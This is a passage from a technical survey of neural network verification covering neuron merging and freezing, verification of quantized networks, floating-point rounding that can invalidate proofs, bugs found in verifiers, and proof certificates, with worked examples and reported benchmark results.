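To decide which merge to undo, the 2019 method runs both networks on the spurious counterexample. It compares each original neuron with the merged neuron, multiplies the largest difference in incoming weights by the difference in values, and separates the neuron with the largest product. With the three neurons above and the input (1, 0), the original values are 1, 4 and 2, and the merged value is 4. The products are 3 × 3 = 9 for the first neuron, 0 for the second and 2 × 2 = 4 for the third, so the method separates the first neuron and leaves the other two merged.

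One refinement step may not remove the counterexample, so the method may need many. In the worst case, it undoes every merge and verifies a network equivalent to the original. The method is therefore complete if the underlying verifier is, but a query can take longer than it would have without merging.

### Faster on most queries, slower on some

Elboher and colleagues tested the method on the collision-avoidance networks, using the complete verifier Marabou with and without merging. Merging raised the number of safety-property queries solved from 35 to 58 out of 90, with a limit of 20 hours per query. For the queries that both versions solved, merging reduced the median time from 63,671 seconds to 1,045.

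The networks that finally settled these queries were larger than the originals, averaging 385 neurons instead of 310. The copying step can quadruple the number of hidden neurons, from 300 to 1,200, before any merging starts. Elboher and colleagues attribute the speed-up to the neurons that remained merged.

On 900 robustness queries, the final networks were much smaller, averaging 104 neurons. Merging cut the median time on queries that both versions solved from 15 seconds to 0.026 seconds. But Marabou solved 893 queries on its own and only 805 with merging. A very crude network was apparently enough for most queries, but the repeated attempts took too long on some of the others.

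Starting with the coarsest possible network worked best. It has at most four neurons per hidden layer, or 24 in total for these networks, so a failed attempt takes little time. Elboher and colleagues had expected better results from a more cautious method that stops merging neurons once any of a set of sample inputs violates the specification, but it was almost always slower.

The 2019 version restarted the search from scratch after each refinement, but the 2022 version by Elboher and colleagues reuses some of the earlier work. Suppose the verifier has shown that no violation occurs while a merged increasing neuron is on. If certain conditions on the other neurons hold, it can skip the case where both original neurons are on in the refined network, because the merged neuron would have been on too. In 1,080 queries with a two-hour limit, reusing work reduced timeouts from 125 to 102. The average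 number of search states fell by about a fifth, but keeping the necessary records took nearly a tenth of the running time.

### Freezing neurons

Merging is imprecise when the weights differ widely. Liu and colleagues therefore add a second operation, which freezes a neuron at a constant. They set an increasing neuron to its upper bound and a decreasing neuron to its lower bound, so, as with merging, the output can only rise. The verifier then adds the constant's contribution to the biases of the next layer and deletes the neuron. In their example, the original network outputs 5 for the input (1, 1). Merging two neurons raises this to 15, while freezing one of them at its upper bound of 2 raises it only to 7.

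Freezing a neuron discards its dependence on the input, as a box does. It also requires bounds on the neuron, which a method such as interval analysis must compute first. Liu and colleagues' tool, NARv, uses the same bounds to choose each step. It picks the neuron with the lowest midpoint between its bounds, then compares the estimated loss from freezing that neuron to the loss from merging it with another.

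The order in which neurons are merged affects the result. Suppose neurons a₁ and a₂ feed b₁ and b₂ in the next layer, with a weight of 1 from a₁ to b₁ and from a₂ to b₂, and 0 otherwise. If a₁ and a₂ are merged first, the merged neuron has a weight of 1 to both b₁ and b₂, and merging those leaves a single weight of 1. If b₁ and b₂ are merged first, a₁ and a₂ each have a weight of 1 to the merged neuron, and merging a₁ and a₂ adds these weights to give 2. Undoing merges in an arbitrary order can produce a network that no longer over-approximates the original. NARv therefore keeps a graph of the dependencies between merges and undoes a merge only if no remaining merge depends on it.

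Liu and colleagues report that NARv reduced verification time by up to 86.3% with Marabou and up to 78.0% with another complete verifier, Planet. It was 11.6 to 26.6 times as fast as the 2019 merging tool. The tests included a network for handwritten digits with 512 hidden neurons and one for CIFAR-10 with 600. The networks had 1,306 and 3,682 neurons in total, but most of these were inputs.

### Merging neurons that behave alike

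Two neurons can have different weights and still produce nearly the same values on realistic inputs. *DeepAbstract* (Ashok, Hashemi et al., 2020) merges such neurons. The method runs the network on sample inputs, records each neuron's values, and uses a standard clustering algorithm to group neurons with similar records. It then keeps one neuron from each group, gives it the summed outgoing weights of the whole group, and deletes the rest.

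This can preserve a network's accuracy well, but the smaller network may output either more or less than the original, so a proof about it may not hold for the original. Ashok and colleagues bound each layer's error by the previous layer's error passed through the weights, plus the distance between each neuron and its representative. They measure these distances on the sample, so the bound holds only for the sample inputs. A neuron that responds only to a spike two millionths wide would be zero on almost any sample, so the method could merge it with a neuron that is always off.

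To make the merging sound, a verifier needs a bound on the difference between neurons over the whole input set. If it shows that neurons h₁ and h₂ never differ by more than ε, it can replace w·h₂ with w·h₁ and allow an error of up to |w|ε. Ashok and colleagues also describe how to transfer a DeepPoly proof of robustness from the smaller network to the original when the groups are tight enough. In their experiments, verification times for some networks fell from thousands of seconds to hundreds.

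### Why the leading tools split cases

Ladner and colleagues conclude that the best tools in 2026, as in the previous year, used graphics processors to compute linear bounds and combined these with branch and bound. None of the 13 tool descriptions mentions merging neurons, so the competition did not compare the two approaches directly.

Branch and bound adapts to each part of the input set. In the two-neuron example, it gives h₁ a different exact formula in each case. A merged neuron, by contrast, has the same weights everywhere, so they must be high enough for the whole input set.

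A graphics processor can also bound thousands of cases in parallel, because they all use the same network. In the merging methods, each new network depends on the counterexample from the previous one, so the attempts have to run one after another.

Merging is also less suited to modern architectures. The published rules are for fully connected ReLU networks. A convolutional layer is fast to compute because it applies the same small set of weights at every position in an image, and merging neurons at different positions would destroy this regularity. The copying step makes the problem worse, since even doubling VGG16's 13.6 million neurons would add a lot of computation.

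Finally, a merged network still needs a verifier, which usually splits cases itself. Merging can at most reduce the verifier's work, and there is now less work to save on the collision-avoidance networks, where merging first succeeded. In 2019, the median safety query about these networks took about 17 minutes with merging and almost 18 hours without. In 2026, α,β-CROWN settled many queries about the same networks in about two seconds each, on newer hardware and without merging.

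## Quantized networks and quantized inputs

Quantization replaces real numbers with a small set of allowed values, each stored in a few bits. Developers quantize networks to save memory and energy, and a verifier can analyse the quantized network directly. A proof about either the quantized network or its full-precision original can also apply to the other, but only with a bound on how much their outputs can differ. A designer can instead round the inputs to a finite set of values and run the network on every one. The result holds for a system that also rounds its inputs in operation.

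### Rounding and clipping

A common scheme uses Q bits for each number, F of them for the fractional part. It stores a real number u as the integer

û = clip(round(2ᶠ · u)),

where "clip" moves anything outside the representable range to the nearest end of that range. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *QVIP*, give an example with Q = 4 and F = 2. The number 1.2345 becomes round(4.938) = 5, which stands for 5/4 = 1.25. Signed four-bit integers run from −8 to 7, so the largest available number is 1.75, and the scheme would store 3 as 1.75 too.

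Each layer multiplies integer inputs by integer weights, adds a bias, rescales the total, rounds it and clips it. In the hidden layers the lower limit is 0, so clipping also applies the ReLU. The paper includes a small network with six bits per number. For the input (0.616, 0.114) it outputs (0.5, 0.625), while the full-precision version outputs about (0.499, 0.640).

Rounding turns the ReLU's two straight pieces into a staircase of up to 256 flat steps for eight bits. Methods based on linear programming work well for two pieces but badly for hundreds. But clipping helps in one respect, because it gives every neuron's output a fixed upper limit.

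### Properties that come and go with the number of bits

A property that holds for a network quantized to four bits may fail when the same network is quantized to eight. Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner (2020) showed in *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?* that adding bits can make a robust network vulnerable or a vulnerable one robust, and that quantizing a full-precision network can have either effect too.

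A network with a single weight shows why. Suppose it computes y = 0.3x for x in [0, 1], and the specification is y ≤ 0.305. The output is highest at x = 1, where it equals the weight.

| Fractional bits | Stored weight | Specification holds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | No |
| 2 | 0.25 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.25 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.3125 | No |
| 5 | 0.3125 | No |
| 6 | 0.296875 | Yes |

The specification holds whenever the weight rounds down. With seven or more fractional bits, the rounding error is at most 1/256, which is less than the slack of 0.005, so the specification always holds. In a deep network, errors from thousands of weights and activations combine, and it is much harder to tell when they are too small to violate the specification.

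The problem also occurs in trained networks. Giacobbe and colleagues analysed a classifier for handwritten digits and found that methods for real-valued networks often gave false conclusions about its quantized versions, whether they reported robustness or attacks. They also found that the gender bias of a predictor of students' grades depended on the number of bits.

More bits may still help on average. In the QVIP experiments, which used networks trained with quantization in mind, those with more bits were generally more robust, although their accuracy was about the same. The average radius within which the classification stayed constant was 5 brightness steps for a four-bit network and 9 for a six-bit one. The comparison is rough because the tool found the exact radius for only 59 of 100 images on the four-bit network and 68 on the six-bit one. Even if the trend holds, a proof about one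 image at one precision does not establish the same result at another.

### What makes the exact problem harder

Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić proved in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* (2020) that verifying quantized networks is PSPACE-hard for a certain kind of specification, whereas verifying real-valued ReLU networks with linear specifications is NP-complete. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, in any amount of time. It includes all of NP, and most researchers believe it is larger.

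The proof starts from formulas in which some variables are universal ("for all x") and others existential ("there is a y"). An existential variable may depend on the universal ones before it, so its values form a table, with up to 2ᵏ entries for k universal variables. The proof stores this table in one number with 2ᵏ bits, and the specification checks all the entries at once with bitwise logic.

In the formula "for every x there is a y different from x", the two cases for x, 0 and 1, form the bit string 01. The network's input supplies the value of y in each case, as a string such as 10. The two strings differ in both positions, so the formula is true. In the reversed formula, "there is a y different from every x", y can't depend on x, so its string must be 00 or 11. Neither differs from 01 in both positions, so this formula is false.

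The extra hardness therefore comes from enormous numbers with short descriptions. For 40 universal variables, each number has 2⁴⁰ bits, or about a trillion, but that width takes only 41 binary digits to write down. Real quantized networks use perhaps four to ten bits. At such widths, a proposed counterexample can be checked quickly by running the network on it, so the problem stays within NP.

Henzinger and colleagues suggest that their theorem helps explain why tools for quantized networks handle smaller networks than tools for real-valued ones. It seems unlikely to explain much of that gap, given the bit widths used in practice. The specifications in the proof are also, as they acknowledge, more expressive than the linear inequalities people usually verify. The staircase explains the gap more directly, since each neuron can have hundreds of cases instead of two.

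### Exact verifiers

Giacobbe and colleagues translated the network and its specification into a formula about strings of bits and gave it to a general-purpose solver. This method accounts for every rounding step but is slow. Checking their eight-bit network took more than three hours per image on average.

Henzinger and colleagues used interval analysis to make the formulas smaller. For example, if a neuron's interval never reaches the upper limit, the formula can leave out the clipping at that limit. The intervals also show how many bits each intermediate sum needs. Adding 784 products of six-bit numbers could require 23 bits, but 11 are enough if the sum always stays between −1,000 and 1,000.

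They tested this on a six-bit digit classifier with hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons. For changes of up to four steps per pixel, the solver settled 54 of 97 queries, compared with one for the best earlier version. Over all radii it settled 318 queries, but only 107 without interval analysis. It still settled 315 without reducing the number of bits. Most of the benefit came from using the intervals to simplify the clipping.

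QVIP uses integer linear programming instead, in which a solver looks for whole numbers that satisfy a set of linear constraints. It introduces a 0/1 variable vᵢ for each step of a neuron's staircase and requires exactly one of them to be 1. If step i has the output tᵢ and covers sums from aᵢ₋₁ up to aᵢ, the neuron with sum z and output y must satisfy

y = Σ tᵢvᵢ and Σ aᵢ₋₁vᵢ ≤ z < Σ aᵢvᵢ.

Only one vᵢ is 1, so the constraints select one step and place z within it. They describe the neuron exactly, and the method is complete.

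With six bits, each neuron would need 64 of these variables, but interval analysis removes many of them. In the paper's example, one neuron rounds (9x₁ − 20x₂)/16, where x₁ lies between 6 and 14 and x₂ between 0 and 6. The result is at most 126/16, which rounds to 8, and clipping raises negative results to 0, so the output is an integer from 0 to 8 and the neuron needs only nine variables.

QVIP was about a hundred times as fast as the solver-based method of Henzinger and colleagues on queries that both methods settled. On a six-bit network with one hidden layer, QVIP settled all 97 queries at radius 4, while the older method settled 54.6%. The networks had only 64 to 100 hidden neurons. Their total counts of 858 to 894 neurons include 784 input pixels and ten outputs.

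More bits did not always make verification harder. With a limit of two hours per query, QVIP settled 26% of queries at radius 6 for the four-bit network with two hidden layers, 4% for the six-bit version and 100% for the ten-bit version. The difficulty depended more on how close the radius was to the point where robustness fails. With four bits, the tool settled every query at radius 2 and 89% at radius 30, where attacks are easy to find.

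### Training quantized networks with intervals

Interval training can also make quantized networks easier to verify. Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2022), in *Quantization-aware Interval Bound Propagation for Training Certifiably Robust Quantized Neural Networks*, carry a lower and an upper bound through every layer, then round and clip both. This is sound because rounding and clipping never reverse the order of two numbers.

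Rounding is a problem for gradient descent, however, because its staircase function has zero slope on every step. The method therefore applies the rounding when it computes bounds but ignores it when it computes gradients. The gradients are approximate as a result, but the final verification includes the rounding.

The verifier splits the input box whenever the bounds are too loose and it finds no attack. For real-valued networks, input splitting may never finish, as with the specification y ≤ 2 for the two-neuron network. A quantized network has finitely many inputs, so enough splitting leaves boxes with a single input, where interval analysis runs the network on that input. The method is therefore complete for quantized networks.

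Splitting may still take too long to finish, because an image with 784 pixels, each of which can change by up to four steps in either direction, has up to 9⁷⁸⁴, or about 10⁷⁴⁸, variants. In the experiments, splitting for up to 20 seconds reduced the share of undecided images at radius 4 only from 3.51% to 3.47% for handwritten digits, and from 19.23% to 18.51% for Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing). Almost all of the success came from training the networks to suit intervals.

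| Data set, eight-bit networks | Standard accuracy | Certified, radius 1 | Certified, radius 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.2% | 98.8% | 95.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 86.3% | 80.0% | 59.8% |

Henzinger and colleagues had reached 53% and 36% at radius 4, on smaller networks without interval training.

The method did poorly on CIFAR-10. One network had a standard accuracy of 83.1% but a certified accuracy of zero. The best certified accuracy at radius 4 was 22.4%, from a network with a standard accuracy of only 30.0%. For comparison, the full-precision CNN-7 network trained with MTL-IBP had a certified accuracy of 35.49% at about twice that radius (8/255).

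Lechner and colleagues attribute the failure to clipping. During training, a neuron's lower bound can fall below the representable range while its upper bound rises above it. Clipping then fixes both bounds at the ends of the range, where small changes to the weights don't move them. The gradient is therefore zero, and training can't tighten the bounds. Lechner and colleagues suggest that ranges that adapt to the bounds might solve this.

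### Carrying a proof between two networks

Let f be a full-precision network and q its quantized version, and suppose that every output of q is within d of the corresponding output of f for all inputs in a region. If q scores class c higher than another class j, then

f_c − f_j ≥ (q_c − d) − (q_j + d) = (q_c − q_j) − 2d.

A margin above 2d in the quantized network therefore guarantees that the full-precision network also gives c the higher score. With d = 0.3, for example, a margin of 0.8 in q leaves a margin of at least 0.2 in f. Because d limits the difference in both directions, a margin above 2d in f also guarantees that q gives c the higher score.

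The factor of 2 covers the worst case, in which the errors lower one score and raise the other. If the errors tend to move both scores in the same direction, a verifier can get a tighter result by bounding the error in q_c − q_j directly.

It often makes more sense to prove a property of the full-precision network, with some margin, and then carry it over to the quantized network that a device uses. The quantized network is simpler to run, but the steps that quantization introduces make it harder to analyse, and verifiers for real-valued networks are much more advanced.

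### Bounding the difference

The obvious way to find d is to bound the outputs of each network separately and subtract. This loses precision for the same reason as interval arithmetic on x − x. Zhang, Song and Sun (2022), in *QEBVerif*, instead carry the difference itself from layer to layer. Suppose a neuron in the original network computes wx, while the quantized one computes w′x′. Then

w′x′ − wx = w′(x′ − x) + (w′ − w)x.

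The first term is the error inherited from the previous layer, and the second comes from rounding the weight. The verifier sums these terms over all the inputs to a neuron, then adds the error in the bias and another half step for rounding the result.

In an example from the paper, the original neuron computes 1.2x₁ − 0.2x₂, with x₁ in [0.4, 0.8] and x₂ in [0.2, 0.6]. Quantization changes the weights to 1.25 and −0.25. Bounding the two neurons separately gives [0.25, 1] for the quantized neuron and [0.36, 0.92] for the original, so the quantized value minus the original lies between −0.67 and 0.64. The layer-by-layer calculation gives a tighter range for this difference, from −0.194 to 0.133. Most of the remaining width comes from rounding the result to two fractional bits, which can change it by up to 0.125 in either direction.

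Clipping needs separate treatment because the original neuron can keep rising after the quantized one has reached its limit. The method has rules for all 18 combinations of how the two neurons can behave over the region. A second version keeps linear expressions in the inputs, as DeepPoly does. If neither version proves the required bound, the tool encodes both networks exactly as a mixed-integer program, which makes the procedure complete.

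The table shows the average width of the output error interval for eight-bit digit classifiers when each pixel may change by up to three steps.

| Hidden layers | Separate bounds | Difference with linear expressions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 100 | 7.95 | 1.02 |
| 2 × 100 | 24.58 | 2.14 |
| 3 × 100 | 55.42 | 3.48 |
| 4 × 1,024 | 226.1 | 6.20 |

For the largest of these networks, with 4,890 neurons, the difference analysis proved 27 of 150 error bounds, while separate bounds proved none. But linear expressions are not always better. On a four-bit collision-avoidance network with a small input region, they gave an average width of 145.7, compared with 0.70 for separate bounds, because the large rounding errors grew from layer to layer.

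In a further test without the largest network, difference analysis alone proved 60.19% of the bounds. Adding the exact encoding raised the share of settled queries to 85.67%, and adding the difference bounds as constraints raised it to 88.59%. Some of these bounds were loose. The error limits tested on the digit classifiers ranged from 1 to 8, and with an error of 8 the margin would have to exceed 16.

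These results also don't directly prove that robustness carries over. The tests bound only the score of the predicted class, but the margin rule also requires bounds on the other scores, which the same layer-by-layer calculation can supply. The definition also compares the networks only on inputs that the quantized one can represent. These include every possible eight-bit image, but for a continuous sensor reading, the bound must also include the error from rounding the input.

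Researchers are still studying the problem. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks*, the 2026 paper mentioned earlier for its account of constrained zonotopes, uses those more precise shapes to analyze it.

### Quantized language models

Developers often release language models with each weight stored in eight or even four bits. The margin argument applies to these models in principle. If a model always chooses the highest-scoring next token (a word or piece of a word), its quantized version makes the same choice whenever the margin exceeds 2d.

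However, this has to hold at every step to guarantee the same answer. Many tokens can be almost equally good continuations, so some margins will be tiny. Once the two models choose different tokens, their later inputs differ, so a bound on their difference for the same input no longer helps. A specification that accepts many different answers would allow some of these changes, but a verifier would then have to consider all the texts that could follow.

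QEBVerif's largest network has about four million parameters, while language models usually have billions. QVIP and QEBVerif also support only feed-forward ReLU networks, not the attention layers of language models. Without a bound on the quantization error, a safety property established for a full-precision language model may not hold for its quantized version.

### Running every possible input

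In *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, Jia and Rinard (2021) put a layer in front of the network that rounds every input to the nearest point of a grid. The network can then receive only finitely many inputs, so the verifier runs it on each one instead of analysing its internals. The running time depends on the number of grid points, not on how many neurons are unstable.

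Replacing each input with the nearest grid point suits the collision-avoidance networks because their training data came from a lookup table. It works like reading the nearest entry of such a table, which was accurate enough for collision avoidance in earlier simulations.

The verifier must check every grid point that inputs within a specification can round to, even if the point itself is outside the specified range. For example, one specification for these networks covers speeds of 1,145 feet per second or more. If the grid has a point every 100 feet per second, a speed of 1,145 rounds to 1,100, so the verifier must check 1,100 even though it is below the range.

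The proof holds for the network together with its rounding layer. Without that layer, the same runs would be ordinary tests. For example, the network with a narrow spike at x = 1/3 outputs 0 at every point on a grid of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on. If the system rounds its inputs to this grid, the spike can never occur and the specification holds. Without rounding, an input of 1/3 still produces an output of 1.

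A Lipschitz bound can extend the result to the original network. If the Lipschitz constant is L and every input is within r of a grid point, rounding the input changes the output by at most Lr. The spike has a slope of a million, so keeping this error below 0.5 requires about a million grid points, and at least one of them would land on the spike and reveal it.

The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of inputs, as it does when covering the input space with small cubes. The table assumes 40 grid values per input and a million runs per second.

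| Number of inputs | Grid points | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,600 | Under a hundredth of a second |
| 5 | 1.0 × 10⁸ | 1.7 minutes |
| 6 | 4.1 × 10⁹ | 68 minutes |
| 10 | 1.0 × 10¹⁶ | About 330 years |
| 30 | 1.2 × 10⁴⁸ | About 4 × 10³⁴ years |

Making the grid twice as fine multiplies the number of points by 32 for five inputs and by 1,024 for ten. Even a very coarse grid doesn't help with images, since 784 black-or-white pixels allow about 10²³⁶ images. Text is already discrete, but a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10²⁵ texts of just five tokens.

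### From single advisories to collisions

Most specifications for the collision-avoidance networks concern one advisory at a time, but whether the aircraft collide depends on a sequence of advisories and on how the aircraft move between them. Bak and Tran (2022) extended input quantization to this closed loop in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*.

They round the state of the encounter rather than the inputs to the network. All the states in one cell then lead to the same advisory, which the verifier can find by running the network once. It can then work out how the whole cell moves under that advisory without analysing the network further.

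Dividing every possible encounter into cells would still produce too many cells. Bak and Tran therefore start from the unsafe states and work backwards to the earlier states that could have led to them. An earlier state matters only if the network would have issued the advisory that leads from it to the unsafe state. Working backwards leaves out the many encounters that never come close to a collision.

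If no such path leads back to a permitted starting state, the quantized system is safe. If one does, it gives a possible collision, which someone can check by simulating the original system without rounding. Bak and Tran concluded that the neural network version of the early prototype was unsafe. Verifiers' proofs about these networks' individual advisories remain valid, but they don't show that the system prevents collisions.

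## Whether the guarantee holds for the program that runs

Proofs about full-precision networks usually treat every weight and activation as a real number, but the program that runs the network uses floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of digits. The computer rounds the result of almost every operation, though much more finely than in a four-bit or eight-bit network. A property can therefore be true of the mathematical network and false of the deployed one. The verifier usually runs in floating point too, and it may have bugs, so it can also report a proof of a property that is false of both.

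### Why the order of additions matters

Single precision, a common format for neural networks, keeps about seven significant decimal digits, and double precision keeps about sixteen. The effect of rounding is easier to see on an imaginary computer that keeps three. Suppose it computes

4 + 4 + 2 + 1,000 − 1,000.

Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and calculates 4 + 4 + 2 + 1,000 − 1,000. Working from left to right, it gets 8, 10, 1,010 and 10. None of these needs more than three significant digits, so the answer is exact. If it starts with 1,000 and adds 4, it gets 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000. The other 4 and the 2 are also lost to rounding, so subtracting 1,000 leaves 0. A computer that keeps four significant digits would get 10 in both orders.

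Each neuron computes a long sum like this, and the software sets the order of the additions. That order can depend on the processor, the software library and the batch size (the number of inputs the program handles at once). When many additions run in parallel, the order may change from one run to the next.

### Images that break a verified claim

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, were the first to show systematically that rounding can invalidate a verifier's results. They used MIPVerify, a complete verifier based on mixed-integer programming, on robustly trained classifiers for MNIST and CIFAR-10. They ran each classifier with five implementations of its convolutional layers. For every implementation, they found an image that MIPVerify had declared robust and a second image, inside the verified ball around it, that the running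 network classified differently.

A proof for an image can be correct for real numbers even though rounding can still change the class. Such images exist because a network's worst-case margin over the ball changes continuously as the central image changes. If the margin is positive at one image and negative at another, then somewhere between them it is positive but smaller than any given rounding error.

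If a designer knows that rounding changes each score by at most d, a margin above 2d rules this out, as with quantized networks. For ordinary networks, d is usually tiny. But Jia and Rinard also showed that someone who chooses the network's weights can exploit rounding to get wrong results from CROWN. This matters to anyone who uses a verifier to decide whether to accept a network from an untrusted supplier.

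### Theoretical and practical soundness

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds contain the output of the real-number network. It is practically sound if its bounds contain every output that the deployed network can produce. Running the verifier in exact arithmetic would achieve only theoretical soundness, since the deployed network would still round its calculations.

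Interval analysis can be theoretically sound even on a computer that rounds, if the verifier rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up. The interval then always contains the exact result. When the verifier adds the sum above from left to right, however, every step is exact, so this rounding has no effect and the interval is [10, 10]. That interval contains the true answer but not the 0 that the deployed program may produce.

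Szász and colleagues prove that the intervals contain the deployed output if the verifier uses the same order, precision and rounding rules as the deployed program. If the order is unknown or varies, the verifier would need to find the orders that give the lowest and highest results. Sorting the numbers by size does not always produce these orders, and Szász and colleagues suspect the problem is NP-hard. More elaborate domains don't help, because on a sum of constants DeepPoly and CROWN do the same calculation as interval analysis. Zonotope tools give somewhat wider intervals, but these can still miss the deployed output.

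To test existing verifiers, researchers modified a classifier of handwritten digits so that its behaviour depended on the precision or the order of additions. Depending on where it ran, a modified network classified either 98.11% or 0.11% of test images correctly. One modified network's accuracy rose from 0.11% to 98.11% on the same graphics processor and library when the batch size increased from 1 to 10.

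They then ran eight verifiers on 100 images each. A verifier passed if it declared none of the images robust.

| Verifiers | Depends on precision | Depends on order, easy | Depends on order, medium | Depends on order, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN | Failed | Passed | Failed | Failed |
| DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ, RefineZono | Failed | Passed | Passed | Failed |

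Szász and colleagues attribute the passes on the medium network to luck, since those tools may use wider intervals or a different order of operations. The hard network never misbehaved in any of the eight environments they tried, so the failures in the last column concern an order that is possible but that nobody observed.

All these networks were deliberately sabotaged. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce sums in which huge terms cancel and leave a small remainder that decides the class, so for a network from a trusted source, the main risk is a proof that holds with almost no margin.

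### False proofs from faulty verifiers

When a verifier reports a violation, anyone can check it by running the network on the counterexample, but a false proof may go unnoticed until someone finds a counterexample.

In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) created queries with known counterexamples. They trained 26 small networks to misclassify a few chosen inputs but resist attacks everywhere else, and kept only the counterexamples that strong attacks failed to find. This left 206 queries, and any verifier that claims to prove one of them has a bug.

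Three tools gave false proofs. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, when splitting neurons, each gave ten on networks with average pooling, which replaces small patches of an image with their averages. Both use a library called auto_LiRPA, which computed wrong bounds without warning when the patches weren't exactly side by side. Its developers have since fixed this. The 2023 version of Marabou gave 29 false proofs, 19 of them on vision transformers. Its developers suspect a problem in how it uses an external solver, but the cause is unknown.

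The bug in auto_LiRPA also shows why agreement between verifiers can be weak evidence, since tools that use the same library share its errors. The annual competition later added SoundnessBench. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) reports that every query in the competition version had a counterexample.

*Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026) tested for the opposite error with 225 queries known to be robust. Some of the networks begin with layers that send every input in the ball to the same point, so the output is constant no matter how complicated the remaining layers are. Of the five verifiers tested, α,β-CROWN did best, proving 193 of the 225 queries robust.

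Several verifiers wrongly reported that some of the networks were not robust. Many of these errors came from numerical tolerances, for instance when the ball's radius was 99.9% of the largest radius at which the network is robust. A separate set of non-robust queries exposed a more serious bug in one popular verifier, which mishandled output conditions joined by "or" and reported false proofs. Its developers have also fixed this bug.

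### How the competition judges answers

The 2026 competition report by Ladner and colleagues has a table of "Incorrect Results (or Missing CE)", where CE stands for counterexample.

| Tool | Count |
|---|---|
| Agate | 955 |
| NeuralSAT | 94 |
| nnenum | 58 |
| SuperSimple | 14 |
| ACT | 10 |
| SobolBox | 2 |
| CORA | 1 |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 |

The other five tools had none. These numbers include both false proofs and violations that a tool reported without a valid counterexample. Many of Agate's 955 errors may be of the second kind, because this early prototype got credit for 254 proofs but no refutations. A tool with no errors may still be unsound. The organizers usually don't know the right answer in advance, so a false proof counts against a tool only if another tool finds a counterexample.

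Rounding complicates this check. In earlier years, a counterexample still counted if it missed the conditions by no more than a small tolerance, so one tool could correctly prove a specification while another got credit for refuting it. The new rule requires a counterexample's input to lie exactly within the specified set. The organizers then run the network on that input with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running networks.

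Suppose the specification is y ≤ 2. If the output is 2.00001, the counterexample is valid, and any tool that reported a proof gets a penalty. If the output is 1.99995, it is 0.00005 short of a violation, which is within the tolerance of 0.0001. The tool that submitted the counterexample still gets its points, but tools that reported a proof get no penalty.

The reference program also rounds, so it might output 2.00001 where the exact answer is 1.99999. A verifier with a correct proof about real numbers would then lose points. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that such borderline cases remain, and that using one set software version only makes the verdict reproducible.

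### Accounting for rounding

Rounding bounds outward is the easiest fix. This widens them slightly and protects against rounding errors in the verifier, but not against those in the deployed network.

An operator can extend the guarantee to the deployed network by fixing the precision, the rounding rules and the order of every sum, and having the verifier follow the same steps. Szász and colleagues consider strong assumptions of this kind necessary. The drawback is that a new processor, library or batch size may require a new proof.

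Another option is to add a safety margin that covers every order. A standard result in numerical analysis says that the rounding error in a sum of n numbers is at most about

(n − 1) · u · (|x₁| + … + |xₙ|),

where u is the largest relative error of a single rounding. For the imaginary three-digit computer, u is 0.5% and the absolute values add up to 2,010, so the error is at most about 40. The resulting range, roughly −30 to 50, contains both 0 and 10. For a sum of 1,000 terms in single precision, the error is at most about 0.006% of the sum of the absolute values. A verifier would have to carry these errors through every layer, which loosens the bounds. It would also need a different formula for fast convolution algorithms that don't compute the sum directly.

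A verifier could instead model every floating-point operation exactly. General-purpose solvers can do this in principle, but Jia and Rinard noted in 2020 that the solvers used for neural networks did not, in order to run faster. Methods for analysing floating-point programs had also not been applied to calculations with millions of operations. Low-bit networks are easier to model exactly because integer sums are the same in any order unless they overflow, and bit-exact verifiers already exist for small low-bit networks.

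### Proofs that a small program can check

According to *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025), proving a mature verifier correct would be close to infeasible because it is a complex library that runs on several platforms, though AI-written proofs about software may change that. Instead, the verifier can output a certificate with each proof, which a much simpler program then checks. A correct checker will reject any certificate that doesn't establish the result, even if the verifier has bugs.

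For ReLU networks, the certificate can follow the verifier's case splits. Take the two-neuron network y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and the specification y ≤ 2.5. With both neurons on, y = 2x₁, so a violation would need

−2x₁ ≤ −2.5 and x₁ ≤ 1.

Adding twice the second inequality to the first gives 0 ≤ −0.5, which is impossible. The multipliers 1 and 2 are the certificate for this case. By the Farkas lemma, such multipliers exist whenever a system of linear inequalities Ax ≤ b has no solution. For each case, the checker only has to confirm that no multiplier is negative, that the variables cancel, and that the right-hand side of the sum is negative. It must also confirm that the cases together cover every input.

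Marabou produces certificates of this kind. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) explains that these certificates must also justify any bounds the verifier derived along the way. For example, if the input to a ReLU is never positive, its output is 0, and later steps may rely on that.

Rounding errors can also affect the checker. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) notes that Marabou's built-in checker is written in C++ and uses floating-point arithmetic. Researchers have therefore written another checker in Imandra, a language in which they can also prove properties of the checker. The method in *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) likewise accepts a certificate only if its equations and inequalities hold in exact arithmetic on fractions.

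Certificates take up a lot of memory because their size depends on the number of cases, which can grow exponentially. Verifiers also have to turn off any optimization that the certificate format doesn't support, which makes them slower. A certificate for the real-number network also doesn't account for rounding in the deployed program.

A proof also doesn't help if the tool has misread the specification. The competition's older file format had no well-defined syntax, so every tool had its own parser and accepted slightly different files. A new version with a formal grammar came into use in 2026. Ladner and colleagues list certificates for all proofs as a longer-term goal.

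### Certificates for merged networks

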